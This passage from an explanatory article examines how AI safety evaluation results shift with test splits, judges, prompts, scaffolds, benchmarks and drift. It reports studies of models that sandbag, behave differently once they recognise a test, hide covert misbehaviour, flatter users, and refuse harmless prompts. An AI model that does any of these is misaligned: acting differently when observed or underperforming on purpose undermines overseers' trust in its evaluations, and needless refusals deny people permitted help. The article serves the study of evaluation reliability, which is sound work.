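No recipe passed all four checks. The closest was AC-AdamW, a variant of a standard training algorithm. It reduced the gap by 15.6 points on the 48 held-out questions, with a 95% interval from 4.6 to 27.3, and its ρ of 0.939 matched its description as a shrinkage method. On the 300 fresh questions, it reduced the gap by only 5.2 points, and passing required more than 7.4. Two more training runs with different seeds also failed, with reductions of 5.4 and 4.7 points on the fresh questions. The transfer check was undefined because the model trained without the defence got every evaluation-style sycophancy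 question wrong.

Konrad and colleagues interpret the drop from 15.6 to 5.2 points as a failure to generalize to new subjects. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the two figures suggest. The interval from the first test includes 5.2, and the two estimates differ by only about 1.5 times the standard error of their difference. The failed check also doesn't show that the effect on new subjects is zero, since a reduction of 5.2 points with a standard error of 3.7 is compatible with anything from a slight increase to a reduction of about 12 points.

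The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem. On the 48 questions, AC-AdamW lowered the model's accuracy in deployment-style prompts by 11.9 points, from 52.9% to 41.0%, and raised it in evaluation-style prompts by only 3.7 points. About three quarters of the 15.6-point reduction in the gap therefore came from making the model worse in ordinary use. The standard requires developers to report this loss but sets no limit on it, so a recipe could in principle pass all four checks by damaging the model. Users who care about accuracy would need to add a fifth check for it.

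#### What the 46 records contain

The audit covers 46 "cells". Most are one recipe trained with one seed on one task, but some are baselines or reference runs. Most cells lack at least one check. Only 14 have results for the first check (the paper elsewhere says 15), and three of those pass it, all AC-AdamW. "No full pass among 46" therefore does not mean 46 failures. Konrad and colleagues say this clearly and use separate labels for a near miss, missing evidence and an undefined check.

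SafeLoRA, a defence that another team published in 2024, is the only recipe with results for all four checks. Konrad and colleagues ran the released code on their own task:

- The gap fell by 5.0 points in the reliability check, but the interval ran from a reduction of 16.0 to an increase of 6.3.
- On fresh questions it fell by 2.7 points, when it needed to exceed 4.1.
- Its ρ was 0.891, the same as with ordinary training. This counts as a failure if SafeLoRA claims to target the unwanted behaviour, and as a pass if it is a shrinkage method.
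- On sycophancy, the gap fell by 30.0 points.

SafeLoRA failed the last check because 30.0 is too far from 2.7, although the defence worked much better on the second task than on the first. It would have passed a rule that required only a clear reduction on the second task. SafeLoRA fails four, three or two checks, depending on how an auditor reads the last two rules. It never gets a full pass, because the first two results don't depend on those readings.

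Konrad and colleagues also audited their own 0.6 threshold by moving it to 0.5 and 0.7. This changed two of the nine listed results, both for experimental recipes (0.558 and 0.682), while AC-AdamW and SafeLoRA kept their classification. They justify 0.6 as a cautious value above the midpoint between 0 and 0.891, and as the halfway point between clusters of results near 0.3 and 0.9. The second justification relies on the audit's own data, so it's good that moving the threshold changed few results. But moving it could not have produced a full pass, since nearly every recipe lacks at least one of the other checks.

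The results apply mainly to one model with two billion parameters and an artificial form of sandbagging. Konrad and colleagues ran a few spot-checks on three other small models, and they do not present the audit as a general verdict on SafeLoRA. At this scale, all four checks took less than an hour per recipe on one graphics processor. The audit supports only the claim that AC-AdamW reduced the gap on one set of held-out questions, through shrinkage and with a large loss of accuracy.

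### When the audit itself is broken

An audit is also software, and its bugs can create or hide a flip. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented this in their own work in *Auditing the Audit*. They checked five safety benchmarks by editing the questions. Some edits changed only the format or wording, which should not affect the answer. Others changed the property under test, for example by turning a toxic sentence into a harmless one. They divided the average effect of the second kind of edit by that of the first. A high ratio suggests that a model's score depends more on the property than on the wording. They tested two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on 200 items per benchmark.

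They found five kinds of failure, none of which a reader could have noticed from the final numbers:

- Edits that had no effect. A change to the answer labels never reached the scoring program for two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, so the "edited" prompts were 100% identical to the originals. An earlier check had found only 0.2% and 1.8% identical because it examined a different part of the code.
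- Answers that the program could not read. A text-matching rule recognized only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA and marked the rest as wrong. Edits that changed the style of the answers therefore changed the score.
- Scoring that did not follow the benchmark. Mistral got 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, which looks like near-perfect fairness, but the program had counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. In TruthfulQA, the correct options always came first, and Qwen scored a perfect 1.000. On ToxiGen, the program examined only the 50 most likely next words, which usually included neither of the two it needed, so it fell back on the same answer every time.
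- Broken pairing. The program resampled original and edited questions separately when it calculated uncertainty, although they came in pairs. The demonstration is thin here, because it comes from a model that Li and colleagues later dropped, with no before-and-after comparison on the same data.
- A ratio with two meanings. BBQ tests for social bias, so a fair model should give the same answer when the person's demographic group changes. Qwen's answers did not change at all, which could mean that the model is fair or that the test does not work. Its score of 0.34 on questions with three options suggests that it may simply have been guessing.

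Li and colleagues introduced the ToxiGen bug while repairing the first failure, and found it only when they looked at the individual word probabilities. After all the repairs, seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark had a different verdict.

Their remedy is a list of six conditions that a result must meet before anyone treats it as confirmed:

| Condition | Rule | What happened in their audit |
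|---|---|---|
| Edits reach the scorer | Fewer than 20% of edited prompts are unchanged, and any text-matching rule reads at least 95% of answers | The question edits on CrowS-Pairs mostly never reached the scorer, which reads only the answer options |
| The model beats guessing | Its score is at least two standard errors above a trivial baseline | Qwen on BBQ was 0.7 points above guessing and needed 6.7 |
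| The denominator is large enough | Format or wording edits move the score by at least 0.02 | For Mistral on XSTest they moved it by 0.012, which produced a ratio of 85 |
| Paired uncertainty | Original and edited items stay together in resampling | The repaired program does this |
| Stated purpose | The report says whether a good model's answer should change | Only proposed, not yet in force |
| Checks after each repair | Someone inspects the scores and adds a test that would catch the bug | Tests exist for three bugs, but the full rule is only proposed |

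No result could have met all six conditions, because Li and colleagues had not yet begun enforcing the last two. The lack of confirmed results therefore doesn't show whether the benchmarks are valid. Of the ten combinations, three were unsuitable for this kind of audit, three relied on scoring that nobody had checked against human labels, two failed a numerical condition, and two remained exploratory. These counts stayed the same when the researchers varied their thresholds within a modest range.

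The study covers two models and one team's code, so it can't show how common such bugs are, but it does show how easily an audit of splits could go wrong. For example, if the auditor's program loaded the old training and test sets from a saved file, every "new" split would return exactly 92%, and the result would look perfectly robust. Comparing the lists of test prompts from two runs would catch this. Li and colleagues also ask auditors to publish a log of every bug, including what the wrong number looked like, how much the fix changed it, and whether an earlier fix had caused the bug.

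### Can an auditor search for a failure?

A researcher can try many analyses and publish the most flattering one, and a critic can publish the least flattering. Suppose the invented filter's true detection rate is 92%, so it deserves to pass. On a random test set of 100 harmful prompts, it would catch fewer than 90 about 18% of the time. An auditor who tried ten separate test sets would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one failure. The chance would be lower with repeated splits of one dataset, because they overlap, but a determined auditor could also vary the labels, exclusions and thresholds to find a failure.

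Multiverse analysis reduces this problem without solving it. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can still add or omit specifications selectively.

One safeguard is to fix the list of analyses in advance. Registering a single analysis isn't enough because, as Steegen et al. point out, it leaves the results of the other reasonable choices hidden. Simonsohn and colleagues discuss registering the whole set of specifications instead. This stops an auditor from choosing analyses after seeing the results, but a critic who already knows that grouped splits lower the score can still register six grouped splits and one random split.

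Audit plans can also change after they are registered. Li and colleagues registered theirs in April 2026 and amended it three days later. They dropped one of three models after its first results, abandoned a planned check by human readers, and found two of their bugs only after registration. They therefore labelled all the later analyses exploratory. Readers could see these changes because the original plan was registered.

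A second safeguard is to use decoys. The 200-seed reanalysis of Claude Haiku's mistakes used shuffled properties, and the permutation test for specification curves works in a similar way. An auditor could also run the full list of specifications on a filter that everyone accepts as good, though such a filter is hard to find. If it fails as often as the one under audit, the list is too harsh. Li and colleagues ran a placebo version of their edits, and the real ratio was at least four times the placebo ratio in only four of eight cases, which they describe as support for some of their results but not all. Konrad and colleagues tested their decision program with an invented card that met every condition, and the program correctly passed it. This shows that the program can return a pass, but not that a good defence would get one.

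The third option is to involve people with different interests. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* asks other researchers to propose the specifications, and demonstrates the method on an international study of how one word makes a related word easier to recognize. In an adversarial collaboration, the developer and a critic would agree on the list of specifications beforehand and write down which results would change their minds. This should work well against one-sided lists, since each side can object to the other's choices. But the developer can refuse to take part, and both sides may overlook the same problem.

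Whichever of these methods auditors use, they must still judge whether a specification fits the claim. One failure among twenty random seeds is weak evidence against the filter, because chance easily explains it. A clear failure on unfamiliar templates would be strong evidence against a claim about all harmful requests, even if every random split passed. An auditor who reports a single failing specification should therefore explain why it matches the claim better than the ones that passed, and show that the failure is larger than sampling error.

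### Audits by AI agents

Running hundreds of specifications is tedious, and AI agents can now do part of the work. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 published papers that used a large US cancer registry. They broke the papers' findings into 2,190 claims, such as "the mean age at diagnosis was 63". An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol read each paper, wrote its own code and tried to get the same results. It reproduced 77.4% of the claims, with a number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. Rates for individual papers ranged from 53% to 99.5%.

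Missing or revised data accounted for about 60% of the 420 failures, papers that did not describe their analysis precisely enough for 11%, and the agent's own errors for another 11%.

The researchers then asked the agent to look for analytical choices that might matter in the 579 findings it had fully reproduced. For each paper, the agent selected up to 20 choices, proposed defensible alternatives, reran the original analysis as a check, and changed one choice at a time. It also rated, from 1 to 9, how much each change affected the paper's conclusions. It flagged 55 findings (9.5%) with a score of 7 or more, meaning that an alternative analysis seemed to weaken or reverse a main conclusion.

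Medical experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases. In nine, they decided that the agent had not shown an important change under a defensible alternative, and the tenth needed further review. Even if the tenth flag proves correct, only one of the ten was right, and with so small a sample the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the papers are fairly robust to the alternatives tested. The agent may also have missed important choices, and these can't be counted without an agreed set of correct answers. Changing one choice at a time also can't reveal effects that appear only when several choices change together.

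Agents used in this way are best treated as a source of suggestions for human reviewers. A developer who treated the 9.5% as a failure rate would greatly overstate the problem, at least for these papers. The objection about selective auditors also applies to agents, because someone who wants a particular verdict could try several and keep the most convenient report. Liu and colleagues cite other recent work in which changing an agent's persona or underlying model changed the conclusions it tended to reach, even when its methods remained sound. The prompts, the model and the number of runs therefore belong on the list that the auditor fixes in advance.

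Cancer statistics are also an easier case than AI safety because the agent has no stake in the result and did not produce the original data. A model that audits another model from its own family may share its blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) explores this problem with a mathematical model. In it, the chance that an audit exposes a fault the first system missed is the product of the chances that the second reviewer catches it, that the evidence is good enough, and that someone reports it. For an internal audit with a second agent from the same family, this chance was between 0% and 5.9%, depending on the type of fault. These numbers follow from the mathematical model's assumptions, not from observed audits, and they leave out anything that human auditors would find on their own.

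## What can change a safety result that splits and thresholds leave untouched?

An auditor who redraws the test items and moves the threshold still uses the same prompt wording, the same software to run the test and the same judge to label the answers. Changing these can shift a result more than a new split does, and running more splits won't reveal that.

### Prompts and test software

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined how often a claim such as "model A is safer than model B" depends on how the evaluator runs a benchmark. They tested three open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B) on about 295 fixed items from each of five benchmarks. They varied the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the randomness of the answers, and the scoring method. One scoring method reads a label from the model's written answer, and the other compares the probabilities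 the model gives to the possible answers. This made 48 configurations for four of the benchmarks and 12 for CrowS-Pairs, which allows only the second method.

For two models, let N_A be the number of configurations in which A scores higher and N_B the number in which B does. With N configurations in total, the disagreement rate is

disagreement rate = min(N_A, N_B) / N

Suppose A scores higher in 30 of 48 configurations, B in 15, and they tie in 3. The rate is 15/48, or 31%, and an evaluator who wanted to recommend B could pick any of those 15. Li and colleagues state that the rate is above zero exactly when at least two configurations rank the models in opposite orders, so a rate of zero still allows ties. This result follows almost directly from the definition, but it gives readers a simple check on any published set of results.

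Converted to counts, their results were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Configurations favouring the usual loser, for the least stable pair | Orderings of the three models, of 6 | Orderings with standard settings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 23 of 48 | 5 | 4 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 21 of 48 | 4 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 17 of 48 | 5 | 4 |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 14 of 48 | 6 | 5 |
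| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 3 of 12 | 3 | 2 |

The choice of configuration could reverse a comparison between models on each of the five benchmarks. The last column leaves out the setting that produces the most random answers and the prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, because neither is standard for these benchmarks. Without them, no two models swapped places on CrowS-Pairs, so the second ordering there must come from a tie. The reversal on CrowS-Pairs therefore depends on the step-by-step prompt.

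The disagreement rate ignores the size of a lead, so a model that wins by one question counts the same as one that wins by a hundred. Two equally truthful models could trade places whenever anything changed. The disagreement rate of 23 out of 48 on TruthfulQA may therefore mean only that the two models compared there are equally truthful.

Li and colleagues also drew three random subsets, each containing 80% of the TruthfulQA items, and scored the models in four basic configurations. Scores typically varied by about 1.5 points between subsets, and the models stayed in the same order apart from one tie. The subsets overlap heavily, so this test understates the effect of using new questions. An auditor who had only redrawn the items this way would have called the ranking stable.

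The choice of evaluation software can also change a result. Li and colleagues ran Qwen through three popular evaluation packages with nominally identical settings, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. One package compares the probabilities of whole answers, while another compares those of the letters A to D. The packages also drew their own test items. Scores on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable across packages, though it is unclear which of these differences caused the gaps.

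According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a LessWrong post, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes got different results in late 2024 when they ran the same maths benchmark on the same model. The institutes traced the discrepancy to how their programs read the answers and how long they allowed the answers to be.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks to see how results changed with the scaffold, the software that lets a model work through a task in several steps. One scaffold, which divides a question among several calls to the model, lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. But it had usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the question on, and a version that kept them recovered 40% to 89% of the loss.

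A follow-up experiment compared the two formats directly on five models. The share of safe answers on BBQ was 83.0% with multiple-choice options and 99.2% when the models answered the same questions in their own words. On a sycophancy benchmark, the share rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. Scores on two factual benchmarks fell by 1.0 and 9.2 points, which is some evidence that the increases did not come from more lenient scoring of open answers. However, the scoring could still be accurate on facts but too lenient on biased remarks.

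An average across models can also hide a scaffold's effect on each one. On the sycophancy benchmark, the scaffold that divides questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between the two models shrank from 38 points to less than 3, while the average over all six models rose slightly. The researcher used Opus to build the test software, which might have favoured that model, but reports that the study's conclusions hold without Opus.

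### The judge

Replacing the judge can change a result more than moving its cut-off. *ASSERT* measured the effect of replacing the judge on 120 conversations in which a simulated user pressured GPT-5.5 to mislead. GPT-5.5 itself, as judge, rated 82% of the conversations acceptable. Repeating the judging gave 81% to 83%, and repeating the conversations gave 82% to 87%. On the original transcripts, Claude Opus 4.7 as judge gave 80% and Grok 4.3 gave 95%.

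The standard of evidence set for the judge also affects the result. The rate rose above 90% when the researchers told the GPT-5.5 judge to flag only unambiguous violations, and fell to about 80% when they told it to flag anything plausible.

Two judges can report similar rates and still disagree about individual transcripts. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges' rates were only two points apart, but they labeled 26 of the 120 transcripts differently. At least one judge flagged 36 transcripts, but both flagged only 10 of them. When each judge was asked for one overall verdict instead of ten separate criteria, they still disagreed on 20.

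The researchers also had each judge score all three systems:

| Judge | Rate for GPT-5.5 | Rate for Opus 4.7 | Rate for Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus by 18 points when GPT-5.5 is the judge and trails it by 17 when Opus is the judge. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error, so sampling error does not explain the reversal. The gaps under the Grok judge are too small to support any ranking. GPT-5.5 and Opus each rank themselves first, which could be favouritism, but Grok does not. The judges may instead have different standards.

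The scoring rule can create failures by itself. *ASSERT* fails a conversation if it violates any applicable criterion. If all ten criteria applied and a judge wrongly flagged each one 2% of the time, independently, then 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18% of conversations with no violations would fail. This is only an illustration, but the baseline result also has an 18% failure rate. A longer list of criteria can therefore make a system look worse even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

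*ASSERT* repeated the analysis for three other concepts. How the system was prompted mattered most for portrayals of disability, as it did for the crisis responses described earlier, but the effect was smaller. Changing the judge, scoring rule or type of prompt never moved the rate for guessing users' sensitive attributes by more than about 6 points. The judge was the most consistent source of variation across the concepts, but an auditor can't assume it will be the largest in a new test.

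Judges agree much more on some questions than on others. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers 21 open models and uses two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The correlation between the judges' rates was 0.990 for refusals of harmless prompts but only 0.356 for compliance with harmful ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, the judges put refusals of harmless prompts at 8.61% and 8.71%, and compliance with harmful ones at 0.11% and 1.12%. If the pass mark were at most 0.5% harmful compliance, the model would pass with one judge and fail with the other. Refusals are usually easy to recognize, but the judges applied different standards to answers that gave partial help or began with a warning.

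To check which judge was more reliable, one of the researchers reviewed 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, and reportedly sided with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These numbers can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, because the reviewer could agree with only one of them each time. The review therefore provides little support for either judge.

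#### How much of the variation comes from the model?

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of the judge with that of the target, the model under test. An auditor model plays a user, the target responds, and a third model judges the conversation. The researchers combined Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes in these roles, on eight Norwegian scenarios with ten runs each. Some targets had their refusal behaviour removed.

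They measured each factor's influence with partial η², which divides the variation due to that factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained remainder:

| Factor | Partial η² | 95% interval | Approximate share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.62 | 39% |
| Probing model | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 14% |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.34 | 12% |

The partial η² values add up to more than 1 because each has a different denominator, so they are not shares of one whole. The last column converts them into approximate shares by treating the three factors as separable, which leaves about 36% unexplained. The target has the largest share, but the probing model and the judge together account for about a quarter of the variation. Gautam and colleagues report similar results for the unmodified targets alone, which suggests that removing the refusal behaviour from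 some targets did not exaggerate the target's share.

Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the judge's effect cancels when an evaluator compares two targets, because a strict judge lowers both scores. The probing model's effect does not cancel in the same way. GPT-5, a frontier model, pushed all the safe targets towards failure when they used it as the probing model, and nearly erased the differences between them. *ASSERT*'s reversed rankings show that judge effects don't always cancel either. The two results may differ because Gautam and colleagues used judges mostly from one model family, while *ASSERT* used judges from three companies.

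### The labels

New splits don't correct wrong labels, and a few wrong labels can change the verdict. If three of the 97 prompts that were labeled harmless and let through by the invented filter were really harmful, the filter would have caught 92 of 103 harmful prompts, or 89.3%, and failed. Three errors would be few for one annotator labeling 200 prompts.

Some conclusions survive a check of their labels. *The Entanglement Wall* studied five probes that separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on broad datasets, with AUROCs of at least 0.996. On pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic, their AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The study's only researcher had labelled all 900 requests in its collection of such pairs, so GPT-5.6 Sol relabelled them without access to the original labels. The two sets of labels matched on 94.2% of the requests.

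The researcher then dropped every pair with a label that the model contradicted, which left 432 of 450. No AUROC on the pairs changed by more than about 0.02, far less than the original fall. The pattern also held under a stricter rule that kept 402 pairs. This check can't detect labels that the researcher and the model both got wrong. Disputed items are also often the hardest to classify, so dropping them can make a test easier, and an auditor should report the result with and without them.

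### The choice of benchmark

Benchmarks meant to test the same property can rank models in opposite orders. Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often models refuse harmless prompts, using several benchmarks and the same judge. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 1.6% of those in XSTest. Teuken, a European model, refused 4.6% and 11.1%, respectively. The 95% intervals for the two models don't overlap on either benchmark, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. Resampling the OR-Bench items a thousand times would not reveal the reversal, because Teuken would refuse less often than Airavata every time.

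The scaffolding study also found that rankings of its six models reversed from one benchmark to another. The choice of benchmark explained 19.3% of the variance in its results, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.4%. The choice of benchmark could explain that much variance without changing the rankings, for example if every model did equally badly on the hardest benchmark. Rankings change only when some models do relatively better on one benchmark and others on another, which statisticians call an interaction.

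The generalizability coefficient, G, shows how much such interactions matter for an average score. In the simplest case, in which every model takes the same n benchmarks, it is

G = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / n)

V_model is the variance of the models' true average scores, and V_interaction is the variance of their relative gains and losses on particular benchmarks, including noise. A value near 1 means that another set of similar benchmarks would probably rank the models similarly, and a value near 0 means that the average is weak evidence of which model is safer in general.

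Suppose the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, and their gains and losses on particular benchmarks have a standard deviation of 7 points. With four benchmarks, G = 4/(4 + 49/4), or about 0.25. Raising G to 0.8 would take 49 benchmarks.

The LessWrong post gives G = 0.000 for the scaffolding study, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752, and concludes that no overall safety score from these data has any reliability. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion, since the true value could be 0, which would make an overall ranking meaningless, or 0.75, which would make it fairly dependable. An estimate of zero can arise when the models' averages differ no more than the interactions would produce by chance, and six models and four benchmarks provide little information about either variance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports 0.251, with an interval from 0.000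 to 0.879. Neither estimate justifies an overall ranking or proves that one is impossible.

An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting each benchmark separately. Gautam and colleagues did this with the largest versions of two models that a Norwegian public agency might buy. Overall, Borealis had a higher safety score and fewer critical failures than Gemma 3, but it had more critical failures in the language category. The agency can then decide which category matters for its service.

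### Behaviour that appears only outside tests

All of the choices so far concern how evaluators test a model. A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, and then every test item can give the same misleading answer. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the difference as

evaluation differential = rate in test-like settings − rate in ordinary use

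Every random or grouped split of a test set estimates only the rate of a behavior in testing, not in ordinary use. In an example by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test conversations, and the developer's limit for ordinary use is 10%. If the differential (the test rate minus the ordinary-use rate) is −20 points, the model schemes in 25% of ordinary conversations and exceeds the limit. More test items would narrow the interval around 5% and make the wrong conclusion, that the model is within the limit, look better supported.

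They also prove that adding ordinary conversations to a test doesn't help if the evaluator reports only the overall average. One model might show a behaviour in every test-like setting and in no ordinary one, while another shows it half the time in both. If the test has equal numbers of each setting, both models average 50%. Reporting the two settings separately would distinguish them, but that requires creating or collecting conversations that the model doesn't classify as tests.

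Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this ability whose developers include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of such recognition in 16% to 26% of test problems, depending on the test, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

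It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

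*SayDo* (2026) is a safety benchmark for models that control robots. Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, it found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The most obviously dangerous tasks may look more like tests and also be easier to refuse, so this gap doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful. The researchers found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

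These studies may also be measuring different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. A model might recognise a test without acting on it, or react to a familiar format without recognising that it is being tested. For a claim about ordinary use, a difference between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use matters whatever its cause.

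### Which choices should an auditor vary first?

How easy a check is to run is a poor guide to how much it could change the result, though auditors may be tempted to vary seeds and thresholds because a short script can do it. For the invented filter, running 1,000 random splits instead of 20 barely made the result more precise. Replacing the judge in *ASSERT* took one more pass over 120 stored transcripts and changed the rate by up to 15 points.

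A better order starts with the choices that could erase the claim's margin. To find them, the auditor estimates how far a defensible alternative to each choice could move the result. Published effects are a rough guide at best because they come from different models and tests, so a small pilot is often worth running. The auditor could have a second judge score 50 stored answers, or ask the model 50 questions in a second format.

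The hypothetical filter passed by two points. Its auditor should first recheck the labels of the 97 prompts the filter let through, since three errors would reverse the verdict, and then test the filter on new templates. Both checks should come before running more random seeds. For a claim that a chatbot rarely helps with harmful requests, the auditor should first check the judge and the choice of benchmark. *ASSERT* recommends against treating a gap between two systems as decisive if it is smaller than the shift that reasonable alternatives produce.

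For a claim that a model doesn't deceive its users or sabotage their work, the difference between tests and ordinary use is the most important factor to check, though it is also the hardest to measure. The auditor could give the model the same tasks with and without the usual signs of a test, or compare the test results with records of real use. If neither is possible, the developer can claim only that the model behaved well under test conditions.

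## How can a change in the system be told apart from a change in the test?

The checks described so far examine one system at one date, but many safety claims compare results from two dates. Suppose the company's filter caught 92% of harmful prompts last year and its new version catches 85% this year. The new version may be worse, or the company may have collected harder prompts or changed its rule for labelling a prompt as harmful.

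*Drift* can refer to any of three changes, so it helps to say which one is meant:

- System drift is a change in a model's weights or in anything around the model that affects the outcome, such as its instructions, its threshold or a separate filter.
- Input drift is a change in what the system meets, for example when attackers find new ways to phrase their requests. Evaluators create a similar change on purpose when they rewrite a test to keep up.
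- Judge drift is a change in the person, rule or model that labels the results.

### The crossed comparison

An auditor can separate these causes by running each version of the system on each version of the test. Suppose the new filter catches 94% of last year's prompts:

| | Last year's test | This year's test |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 92% | not run |
| New filter | 94% | 85% |

If R(system, test) is the detection rate, the change in the reported result splits into two parts:

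R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(new, old) − R(old, old)] + [R(new, new) − R(new, old)]

The new filter scored 2 points higher than the old one on last year's prompts. Changing the test lowered the score by 9 points, which results in the reported fall of 7 points.

This calculation changes the filter first and the test second. The auditor could just as well change the test first, which requires the missing result for the old filter on the new test. The answer can depend on that result:

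| Old filter on this year's test | Effect of the new test, on the old filter | Effect of the new filter, on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −12 | +5 |
| 83% | −9 | +2 |
| 88% | −4 | −3 |

The two orders agree only in the middle row. In the last row, the new filter is better on last year's prompts and worse on this year's, so whether it improved depends on the prompts. Averaging the two orders would give a filter effect of −0.5 points and hide both the gain and the loss, so it is better to report all four results.

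Sampling error applies here too. If each test has 100 harmful prompts, the 9-point gap between 94% and 85% has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The 2-point gain compares both filters on the same prompts, so its uncertainty depends on the verdicts that changed. Suppose the new filter catches five of the eight prompts that the old one missed, but misses three that the old one caught. Chance alone could easily produce a five-to-three split (p = 0.73), so the comparison doesn't show that the filter improved.

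If the judge has changed too, there are eight combinations of system, test and judge instead of four. The extra four take little work if the evaluator has kept the old answers, because the new judge can score those. Running an old system on a new test is often harder, since the developer may have withdrawn the system.

### A rewritten test

The results in *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) show how much the order can matter. The researchers rewrote the prompts of AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark that covers the risks named in government regulations and company policies. The new prompts are more realistic, and half of them begin with an appeal to authority. They gave the old and new English prompts to the same 14 models. The same judge scored all the answers, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

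The average score fell by 0.06, although no model had changed. The effect varied a great deal between models. Two of them serve as an example:

| | AIR-BENCH 2024 | *AIR-BENCH Live* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Suppose a company tested Llama on the old prompts, replaced it with Kimi, and tested Kimi on the new prompts. The safety score would barely change, from 0.61 to 0.62, even though Kimi scores 0.20 higher than Llama on the old prompts and 0.02 lower on the new ones. Subtracting the average difference between the prompt sets, 0.06, from old scores wouldn't make them comparable with new ones, because Kimi's score fell by 0.19 and Llama's rose by 0.03.

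GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets, but only because moderation software blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so these scores describe the moderation software. If OpenAI or Anthropic loosened its moderation, its model's score could fall without any change to the model's weights, and an evaluator who had recorded only the model's name could not explain the drop.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

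Even when the test stays the same, a change in scores can be misinterpreted. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number is prime apparently fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that the model was getting worse.

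Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. On the original test, a program that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither can tell the two kinds of number apart. The test had measured a change in the model's default answer, which readers mistook for a loss of mathematical ability.

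Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which is still a large fall but a third of the original one. The two teams' accounts of the March version remain hard to reconcile, because a model that nearly always answers "prime" would score about 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, not 84%. Both accounts fit the June version's 51%, which is about what a model with one default answer would score.

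The same paper reported that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as submitted had fallen from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the scoring program tried to run the marks too. The questions and the scoring rule were the same in both months, but the rule no longer suited the new version's answers. An auditor who repeats an old test on a new model should read some of the failures before concluding that the model got worse.

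### Splits by date

A split by date shows how well a fitted system performs under input drift, because the system stays fixed while the test items get newer. Malware detection researchers developed this method because malware writers keep changing their programs to avoid detection.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues set out the rules in *TESSERACT* (2019), using about 129,000 Android apps from three years. Other researchers had published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors. Many of these scores came from random splits, which let a detector train on apps that appeared later than the ones in its test. No real detector can do that. *TESSERACT* sets three conditions:

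1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. The harmful and harmless items in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can learn to recognize the date instead of the malware.
3. The test must contain a realistic share of harmful items.

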